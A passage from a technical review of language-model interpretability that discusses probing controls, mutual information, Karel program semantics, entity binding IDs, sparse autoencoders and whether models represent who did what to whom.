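where p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 99% costs about 0.015 bits. If the vectors make the property easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and the rest of the message is cheap.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. As expected, its codelength was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had shorter codelengths for the real tags.

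Codelength is thus a steadier measure than accuracy, and it removes the need to choose a probe size by hand. But it doesn't show whether the interpreting happens in the model or in the probe, because a simple rule applied to a record of the words also gives a short code.

### The sentence already contains the answer

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that probing for information is misconceived. Let S be a sentence, R the vectors that a model computes from it, and T the property of interest. The mutual information I(T; R) is the average amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Computing R from S can lose information about T but can't add any, so R contains no more of it than S does.

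Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that a model gives different vectors to different sentences, which is almost certain when the vectors consist of real numbers. Then a function f⁻¹ could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, and

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(R)) = I(T; S)

The two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also holds for an untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore reveal nothing about the model, only something about the language.

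Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. They argued that researchers estimating how much linguistic information a representation contains should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves much of it. They compared BERT, a 2018 transformer, with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about grammatical relations.

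The proof is sound, but it concerns a reader with unlimited decoding ability. Pimentel and colleagues granted that a model might make information easier to extract, and they urged others to define ease of extraction properly. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) attempted this in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* by measuring what a reader could extract after seeing a limited amount of data. On this measure, processing can add usable information.

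Ease of extraction matters inside the model too, because later layers have limited means of extracting information from earlier layers' output. The sentence "Claudine aime Robert" already contains the information about who loves whom, so a model can only make that information more usable. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is now that a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a stated control. A linear probe's failure shows only that the property can't be extracted linearly at that point in the model.

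### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for the situation that a text describes, rather than for properties of words such as parts of speech. Their Alchemy texts give the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Their TextWorld texts come from adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys.

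Li and colleagues used two transformers, BART and T5, in which an encoder reads the whole text and a decoder writes the continuation. Attention in these encoders runs in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's opening description can reflect what later instructions do to the beaker. They trained the models further to continue such texts, then froze them. A linear probe used the vectors at an object's mentions to predict which propositions about it were true at the end of the text, such as that the second beaker has two units of green. In TextWorld a proposition could also be unknown, for example if the player had not looked inside a chest.

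| | Alchemy: objects right (%) | Alchemy: whole states right (%) | TextWorld: objects right (%) | TextWorld: whole states right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

An object counts as right only if the probe gets every proposition about it right, and a whole state counts as right only if the probe gets every object right. (In TextWorld, pairs of objects count too.) The probe clearly beats guessing, though in Alchemy it recovers only one complete state in seven. Li and colleagues argued that a linear probe is too weak to work out the states from the words, and the low scores on the untrained network support this. But training might also produce a more orderly record of the words, from which even a weak probe could work out part of the state.

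Newer work suggests that models may not keep a running account of the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models handle texts about the contents of boxes. The models tended to gather the relevant context and compute a box's state when asked about it, rather than update the state of every box after each sentence.

### The same instructions with different meanings

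Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment to distinguish a model's grasp of a situation from a record of symbols. They used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version has an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers, five instructions (move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker), and no loops or conditions.

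They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one from five random starting grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids and their final grids as tokens, followed by the program, but never showed the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token in these texts. They then tested the model on 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids, and for 92.4% of the sets it wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid.

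Jin and Rinard then probed for the unseen states in between. At each instruction the model wrote, they averaged the model's activations across the layers into one vector. They ran the program up to that point to find the robot's direction, its position relative to its start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its accuracy on these three features. A linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and a probe with two scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose together.

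These results fit the idea that the model keeps track of the robot. But the vectors might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, while the probe learns from its labels what each instruction does. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels can't test it, because they destroy the systematic relation between a program's instructions and its effect. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the instructions mean but kept that relation systematic.

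| Instruction | Original meaning | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | go forward | go forward | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | go forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

The control then has four steps.

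1. Keep the trained model, its programs and the saved vectors exactly as they are.
2. Run every program again from the same starting grid, but with the alternative meanings, and write down the new states.
3. Train a new probe of the same design to predict the new states from the old vectors.
4. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

A robot facing north runs the program "turnRight, move". With the original meanings, it ends up one square east, facing east. With the flip meanings, it ends up one square west, facing west. With the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

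If the vectors contain only a record of the symbols, both probes start from the same material and have the same kind of work to do, so they should score equally well. If the vectors contain the robot's actual state, the original probe can read it off, while the new probe has to work out the alternative state from it. The new probe should then do worse. The scores for the current state were:

| Probe | Original (%) | Flip (%) | Adversarial (%) |
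|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Both alternatives scored lower with every type of probe, and also when the probes predicted states one or two steps earlier or later. Jin and Rinard therefore rejected the syntactic record hypothesis. But the probe with two hidden layers scored only 1.7 points lower on the flip meanings, which the model had never encountered. Some of that success may come from converting the real state into the flipped one, since in open ground the flipped path mirrors the original. The control is evidence that the model contributes something, but it can't show how much of the 82.3% comes from the model and how much from the probe.

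Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model was recalling states from its training texts. Those texts showed only where programs of at least six instructions ended, so the model can't have stored the results of shorter ones. The probe with two hidden layers still got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time after one to five instructions, and 87.6% after six. Its accuracy on position fell steadily, from 93.3% after one instruction to 74.9% after five and 73.6% after six, as you'd expect if small errors build up.

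With the linear probe, however, accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the point at which the training texts begin to show results. Jin and Rinard took this as a sign that the model does some retrieval alongside the computation. The test is still good evidence that the model does more than look up whole programs.

### What the control takes for granted

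Jin and Rinard's control comes closest among existing tests to distinguishing meaning from a record of symbols, because it changes only how the symbols are interpreted. If the activations fit one interpretation better than another that is equally easy to compute from the symbols, they must contain more than a record of the symbols.

The control therefore depends on the two interpretations being equally hard to compute. In a companion paper, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found two faults in an earlier version of their experiment. The first is that the adversarial meanings may be harder to compute. Normally, putMarker and pickMarker don't affect the robot's position or direction, so a probe can ignore them. With the adversarial meanings, all five instructions affect one or the other. The new probe might score lower for that reason alone, even if the vectors were only a record.

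The other fault is that the model's prompt included the final grids, which come from running programs with the original meanings, so the vectors could contain hints that helped only the original probe. Jin and Rinard report a variant that removes these hints by blanking out the final grids and feeding the model randomly generated programs. The adversarial gap remained large, at 12.5 points for the current state with two hidden layers, but the adversarial meanings could be harder than the original ones. The flip meanings avoid that objection, and their gap almost disappeared, never exceeding 0.7 points for any probe or time step.

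*Latent Causal Probing* sets out what a fair alternative needs. Let M be the original meanings and M′ the alternative ones, and let acc(X, Y) be a probe's accuracy on states computed with meanings Y, when the model was trained on texts generated with meanings X. M′ is a valid baseline if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

Suppose a probe on the actual model does better with the original meanings, so that acc(M, M) > acc(M, M′). Since acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), it follows that acc(M, M) > acc(M′, M), which means the same probe would have done worse on a model that had learned the other language. Part of the probe's accuracy must therefore come from what the actual model learned, and researchers can show this without training a second model.

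Jin and Rinard repeated the experiment with randomly generated programs, using the starting grid instead of the final one. They rotated the meanings of move, turnLeft and turnRight and left the marker instructions alone. For states after six to ten instructions, which the training texts show as final states, the gap was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For shorter and longer programs it was about 4 and 7 points. Swapping only move and turnLeft gave nearly the same gaps. This is better evidence than the original control gave, because applying that swap twice restores the original meanings, so the two languages differ only in which word has which meaning and neither can be harder than the other.

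Swapping turnLeft and turnRight also meets the conditions, but it gave a gap of about zero. The cause is probably mirror symmetry again, because a probe can easily convert one answer into the other. A good alternative must therefore be as easy to compute from the words as the original, but hard to compute from the original meaning. A gap can support a claim about a model, but the lack of one can't refute it, because the alternative may have been too similar to the original.

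Even a clear gap does not settle whether the model represents truth conditions or only translates, because the model received the grids as strings of tokens, just as it received the programs. It could pass the control with excellent rules for turning one grid description and an instruction into the next grid description, and those rules could be a recursive translation manual. The control can show only that the model has computed the consequences of the instructions, in whatever code it uses.

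### From grids to English

The control needs a second meaning for the same text, and natural language rarely offers a suitable one. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. In the French fragment, we could reverse "aime", so that "Claudine aime Robert" is true if and only if Robert loves Claudine. This reading is no harder than the usual one, but a probe that can identify both people only has to swap them, as with left and right turns. Nobody seems to have published a version of the control for natural language.

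The most similar recent study, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), also uses programs. It keeps the programs the same, gives the model altered rules for what they do, and measures whether the model's reasoning follows those rules. As the title indicates, models tend to fall back on the meanings they learned in training. This finding is about their answers, so it doesn't show whether their activations contain the usual meanings or a record of the words.

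For English, researchers still rely on carefully chosen comparison sentences, which can overturn a result. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) is about the difference between "Larry stopped the car" and "Larry caused the car to stop". The longer wording suggests to most readers that he did it in some unusual way, perhaps without using the brake. A probe distinguished the two kinds of sentence with 96.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer, which might suggest that the model represents the difference in meaning.

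The paper then tried sentences with a similar structure but no such suggestion, such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt". Probes picked these out with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy. Without this test, the probes' results would have been mistaken for evidence about meaning, when they had mostly been detecting that one clause was embedded in another. An early layer may still contain some information specific to causing.

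### Present but perhaps unused

Even when a control leaves no doubt that the activations contain a property in a convenient form, the model may not use it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recover syntax from various models with how reliably those models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The syntax probes' results were significantly related to the models' performance on only one kind of grammatical test, the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents. The results of a control probe unrelated to syntax were closely related to performance on irregular word forms.

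*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar gap for sentences in which the verb determines who does something. In "Claudine persuaded Robert to leave", Robert is the one leaving, but in "Claudine promised Robert to leave", it is Claudine. Picking the name nearest to "leave" works only for the first sentence, so it takes sentences with verbs like "promise" to test whether a model follows the verb. The paper treats what a probe can recover in such cases and what the model expresses in its output as separate quantities.

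Interventions can show whether a model uses some information, but removing information is hard. A common method deletes the one direction in activation space that a linear probe relies on, but the same information may also lie along other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

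Li and colleagues avoided that problem in their beaker experiment by replacing information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, then had the first text empty the first beaker and the second text empty the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with the matching vectors from the second text. The mixture corresponded to a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. T5 then wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts.

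So the decoder uses what those vectors contain. But the vectors might encode the fact that the second beaker is empty, or they might encode only that somebody drained it, leaving the decoder to infer that it is empty. The decoder would produce the same instructions in either case.

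## Do features inside a model show who did what to whom, or only which concepts are present?

A probe can find only the property its training data is labelled for. To find out what else an activation contains, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into parts without using labels. They then have to work out what each part stands for.

### From activations to features

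The method assumes that an activation is a sum of concepts, each with its own direction, and that only a few concepts are present at any one token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write this as

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where x is the activation, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction for concept i, and fᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the fᵢ are zero.

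A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions from a large collection of activations. It turns each activation into a long list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

f = τ(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The function τ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is one direction, or feature, and there are many more features than x has dimensions. In a common version, training minimises

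loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity term, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature activity and so encourages the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features.

Training does not label the features, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active and look for what the passages have in common, or ask another language model to find it. The labels can describe meaning or grammar. Examples in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) include "mentions of theorems and mathematical concepts" and forms of the verb "to be".

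An autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same design, except that it reads the vector going into an MLP and predicts the vector coming out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one on a particular prompt:

contribution of s to t = f_s × (d_sᵀ J e_t)

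Here d_s is the direction that feature s adds to the residual stream, e_t is the direction that feature t responds to, and J describes how the parts of the model between them carry a small change from s to t. An attribution graph shows the largest contributions as arrows leading from the input words to the output token. Researchers at Anthropic have drawn one for a model finding antonyms in several languages.

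The calculation behind the graph holds the attention weights fixed at their values on that prompt. This is a serious gap for working out who did what to whom, because the answer may depend on which word attention reads from. A graph can show that information about the doctor reached the output without showing why attention read it from "doctor" rather than "nurse".

### The same concepts in two sentences

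Suppose a model processes "The doctor treated the nurse", and its activation at the full stop contains a feature for doctors, one for nurses and one for medical treatment. "The nurse treated the doctor" could activate the same three features. Because the features are added together and order doesn't affect a sum, the two activations could be identical, although the sentences have different truth conditions.

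Reading the features at each word separately would recover the word order, but order alone doesn't show who did what to whom. "The nurse was treated by the doctor" mentions the nurse first, yet the doctor is the agent (the one who acts) and the nurse is the undergoer (the one acted on).

A dictionary of features could instead have one feature for a doctor who acts and another for a doctor who is acted on, so the two sentences would activate different features. But if the two doctor features have nothing in common, the model has to learn every new noun once for each role. It would then have a small list of noun-role pairs, though not a list of whole sentences.

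To implement a compositional theory, a model needs a state for each word that stays the same across roles, and a state for each role that stays the same across words. It must also join these states so that later layers can recover which word had which role. In the French fragment, axiom A1 contributes Claudine to a sentence whether she loves or is loved, and axiom A4 determines which role she has.

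The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how vectors can do this, using tensor products. Take doctor = (1, 2) and nurse = (3, 1) as word vectors, and agent = (1, 1) and undergoer = (1, −1) as role vectors. To bind a word to a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a two-by-two grid. To represent a sentence, add the grids. (The verb would need a role of its own, omitted here.)

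| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| doctor ⊗ agent | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| nurse ⊗ undergoer | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: the doctor treated the nurse** | **4, −2** | **3, 1** |
| nurse ⊗ agent | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| doctor ⊗ undergoer | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Sum: the nurse treated the doctor** | **4, 2** | **3, −1** |

Averaging the two numbers in each row gives the agent, which is (1, 2), the doctor, in the first sentence and (3, 1), the nurse, in the second. Taking half the difference between the left and right numbers gives the undergoer, which is (3, 1), the nurse, in the first sentence and (1, 2), the doctor, in the second. Both steps are linear, so a linear probe could learn them.

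The left-hand numbers, 4 and 3, are the same for both sentences because they are the sum of the two word vectors. Only the right-hand numbers, which change sign, show who treated whom. A method that picked up only the left-hand numbers would detect both people but miss their roles.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether real networks use codes like this. They generated sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs, which allow 29,645 combinations. To approximate a model's activation at the full stop, they trained one vector for each word and each role, followed by a single linear map W. This approximation accounted for over 60% of the variation in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and over 90% in three models designed to turn sentences into vectors.

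Replacing a network's own encoding with the approximation also tests whether the network uses the code. After this replacement, small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

The sentence results are weaker evidence of composition than they look. The subject always came first, so the approximation may have captured position instead of role. If the word vectors are long enough, W can also map "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" to two unrelated vectors, so a list with a separate vector for each word-role pair would fit just as well. A stricter test would be to leave every sentence with the linguist as object out of the fitting, then check whether the vector learned from "linguist" as subject predicts the activations for those sentences.

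### Which things go together

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt looked for binding by changing activations. They gave Meta's LLaMA models short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France.

They proposed that the model labels each pair with a binding ID, a vector that it adds to the activations of both members. If e is a person, a is a country and k is the number of the pair, then

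activation at the person = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f depend on the word, while the vectors b depend only on the pair. When asked about Bob, the model looks up the country whose binding ID matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two pairs' binding IDs by averaging over 500 texts, so that the differences between particular names and countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the proposal is right, the model should now pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France.

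The model's accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Switching the IDs of the names had almost the same effect. Switching both should cancel out, and accuracy did return to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had hardly any effect. Swapping the activations' positions in the text, by altering how the model encodes position, also made little difference.

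Binding IDs carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, IDs taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for that task's own IDs and about 30% for random vectors. IDs from short biographies transferred less well, at 47%, and binding worked by a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

So the model has a state that does the same job for different words and, to a large extent, for different subjects. This is close to what Davies meant by a causal common factor, here for pairing things up. But a binding ID shows only which things belong together. That is enough for Alice and France, because Alice must be the one who lives in France. If the doctor and the nurse shared a binding ID, it wouldn't show who treated whom.

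*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used binding to read whole propositions out of Tulu-2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each passage described where two people lived, their jobs and what they liked to eat, six propositions in all.

1. Linear probes find the names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly any two of those activations are bound to each other.
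3. Each country, occupation and food goes with the name to which it is most strongly bound.

To get the similarity score, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding between two names and two countries, then measured which small changes to the activations restored the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the binding. They built the probes using simple template sentences and tested them on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly. "Overlap" is the number of propositions that appear in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either.

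| Passages | Probe: all six right (%) | Probe: overlap (%) | Asking: all six right (%) | Asking: overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 78 | 40 | 78 |

When the similarity score used a random 50-dimensional space, the probe never got all six right. When the template passages began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers were all correct only 7% of the time, but the probe's were all correct 98% of the time. The activations therefore contain the pairings from the passage even when the model's answers don't match them. This result would be hard to explain if the probe only detected the answer the model was about to give.

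The word "proposition" slightly overstates what the probe recovers, though, because the probe never decodes the relation itself. It outputs that Carol lives in Italy because "Carol" is bound to a country. If the passage said that Carol loathes Italy, the probe could still output that she lives there. The 50 dimensions also partly reflect word order, and the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second and third of three people. Feng and colleagues left the binding of words to roles for future work. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits them with exploiting the compositional structure of propositions, but points out that probing in general can't find propositions nobody thought to look for.

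Two years later, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, added relations. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. The paper numbers the people and the relations in order of appearance, so Perm belongs to person 1 and relation 2 (lives in), and Berlin to person 2 and relation 2.

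In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear method recovered the person number and the relation number almost perfectly from the activations at the place names, using two to five dimensions. When plotted, the activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. Dai and colleagues then gave the model an incomplete analogy ("Sean to Perm, Jose to?") and shifted the relation number in its activations by one. The original answer became less likely, and the answer from the neighbouring cell became more likely. Disturbing the same number of random dimensions had little effect.

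Unlike binding IDs, the grid separates where Jose was born from where he lives. On a test from the propositional-probe study, it picked the right person 95% of the time when the text matched gender stereotypes and 94% when it didn't, for example when the text said that the CEO was a woman.

The relation number in a cell doesn't by itself determine what the verb means, because "lives in" can be relation 2 in one text and relation 1 in another. Still, relations with similar meanings ended up close together in the grid, which suggests that the cells also carry some information about meaning. The texts were synthetic, and Dai and colleagues did not study what happens when something listed under one entity also becomes an entity. "The doctor treated the nurse" raises a similar problem, since either noun could fill either place.

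### Who treated whom

The most direct test of roles concerns a part of the activation called the workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified it with a refinement of the logit lens. Earlier layers may represent things differently from the final one, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix

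J = average of ∂(final-layer vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

taken over many positions in a thousand texts. J says how, on average, a small change at one layer alters the final layer at the same position and later ones. Multiplying an activation by J before the final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model produce that word, now or later.

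Every token has its own direction at each layer. The workspace, or J-space, consists of sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations but has a large effect on what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby".

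Gurnee and colleagues also split the activations for various concepts into a workspace part and a remainder. Swapping the workspace parts of two concepts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. They acknowledged that the J-lens produces only a list, so it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how they are related. They left open whether the workspace has any further structure.

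Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *A Bag of Concepts?* using three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had been trained to follow instructions. They wrote sentences in families of four, covering each combination of one person's role and position in the sentence. The family below is their worked example. The question "Who treated someone?" follows each sentence, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "doctor" to its probability for "lawyer".

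| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | first | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | second | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | undergoer | first | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | undergoer | second | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in all four sentences, whatever the word order. The main experiments used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four grammatical constructions, for 2,400 sentences per model.

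Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. They gave each probe either the full residual stream, the workspace part, the remainder, or a random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace part had word directions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
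| Full residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Remainder | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

Information about roles, meaning who did what to whom, is almost entirely outside the workspace. Reading a tensor product might require multiplying dimensions together, but probes that could do this didn't close the gap between the workspace and the random subspace.

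The high probe scores for the full residual stream may not show that the model represents who did what to whom. The doctor is the agent when she comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, so neither order nor voice alone predicts her role. If the activation recorded order and voice only along two separate directions, a linear probe couldn't combine them, so something in the model has to do that. But these probes were trained and tested on the same pair of people, and each pair appears in only 16 kinds of sentence. An activation with thousands of dimensions can keep 16 kinds apart, and a linear probe could then learn almost any labels for them. A control task with arbitrary labels would show how much of the accuracy comes from this.

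Stronger evidence of composition would be a probe that was trained to identify agents in doctor/nurse and teacher/student pairs and could also identify them in driver/passenger pairs. At the end of the sentence, such probes scored only 28% on the full residual stream. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup, since probes on every source of activations scored below chance at that position. At the person's own token, probes scored 59% to 64% on the full stream but only 51% to 52% on the workspace. It is hard to learn a general role from just two pairs, so the low scores don't rule out a shared state for agents. But the results support one only weakly, despite near-perfect scores within pairs.

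Dawlah and colleagues tried to change the roles by steering. They fitted a direction that should make a given person more of an agent and pushed the activation along it. In Gemma-3-12B, this raised the person's score as agent by 0.94, and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.99. A random direction changed it by only 0.01.

However, a push could raise the score for "doctor" simply by making the model more inclined to say the word. The study therefore compared sentences where the doctor acts with sentences where she is acted on. A real change of role should shrink the gap between the two kinds of sentence, while a general preference for the word should raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. In all three models, the gap changed no more than it did after a push along the direction for somebody who wasn't in the sentence. This negative result is weak because a separate check on the editing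 method failed. Swapping one person's identity for another's changed the probability of the new name by less than half a percentage point, and the study required a change of at least five points.

Finally, they removed the ten most active workspace directions at one layer and tested the models on questions about roles and, for comparison, questions about which person matched a professional description. The "extra loss" below is the share of the score margin lost on role questions minus the share lost on comparison questions when the directions are removed at the person's token.

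| Model | Roles right before (%) | Roles right after (%) | Extra loss, workspace (points) | Extra loss, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 76.8 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3 | 73.6 | 27.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.5 | 0.6 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result. Gemma-3-12B also got worse at the comparison questions and failed a check that the two kinds of question were equally hard. The damage to Gemma-3-27B-IT recurred with two other versions of the lens. But it differs from Gemma-3-12B in both size and instruction training, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

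Removing the workspace harms the model's answers about who did what to whom, even though the workspace reveals little about these roles. The model may need the workspace to find or use a role that it represents elsewhere.

### When a feature stands for a whole phrase

A list of concepts can leave out roles, and a larger dictionary might help by adding features for more specific things. As dictionaries grow, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. A feature for nurses, for example, might split into one for hospital wards and one for school nurses. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broad one. A feature for words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information.

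The sparsity term encourages the autoencoder to combine concepts that often occur together into one feature. Suppose two such concepts have directions at right angles and are each present with strength 1. Using two features adds 2λ to the loss. One feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with strength √2, which adds about 1.41λ. For three concepts, the penalty falls from 3λ to about 1.73λ. If "the doctor treated the nurse" were common enough in the training data to justify its own feature in the dictionary, the autoencoder could lower its loss by using a single feature for the phrase, even if the model had composed it from three separate states.

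A feature for a phrase is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the phrase. An autoencoder might also represent a stored phrase using features for its words, so finding only word features doesn't rule out that the model stores the phrase.

Bolik and colleagues tested whether features add up when words are combined. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus others for "yellow". Sufficiently large autoencoders behaved this way on artificial activations made by adding known directions. In real models, across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the features active at the noun changed in ways that didn't match how people judge the change in meaning. Some features of the bare noun disappeared when an adjective came before it. Bolik and colleagues conclude that features don't simply add up in natural text.

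The failure may come from the autoencoder, or the model may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow". Davies worried about the second possibility, using the example of a pattern for "coffee" that shifts with its context. Some autoencoders also fail this test by design, because they allow only a fixed number of active features, so each new feature must replace an old one.

A dictionary can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, autoencoders for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained models on how accurately they rebuilt activations and how well automatic labels described their features. This may be partly because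 even a random network preserves information about its input words, so a feature can respond consistently to one word. Heap and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that learned features were easier to interpret than several alternatives. This held for dictionaries of different sizes, and also when the test used random passages instead of those where a feature was most active. Bolik and colleagues found that passages with similar sets of active features tend to be about similar things, such as political conferences. These findings support using features to find out what a text is about.

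Zhang and McCoy give a reason to think that features can represent roles. If an activation is a tensor product passed through a linear map, it is also a sum of directions, one for each word-role pair. Autoencoders assume this form, with "doctor as agent" and "doctor as undergoer" as separate features. Autoencoders that Zhang and McCoy built directly from their approximations worked about as well as ordinary ones.

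On this view, a feature dictionary could show who treated whom, but it would list "doctor" as agent and "doctor" as undergoer as separate entries, with nothing to mark that they involve the same word. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* calls the result a "flat dictionary", which gives little information about how its features are related. To learn whether the model itself uses one state for "doctor" in both roles, researchers would need more than the dictionary entries. They could, for example, change what "doctor" contributes as agent and check whether its contribution as undergoer changes too.

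## Can intervening on activations tell a composed process from a list?

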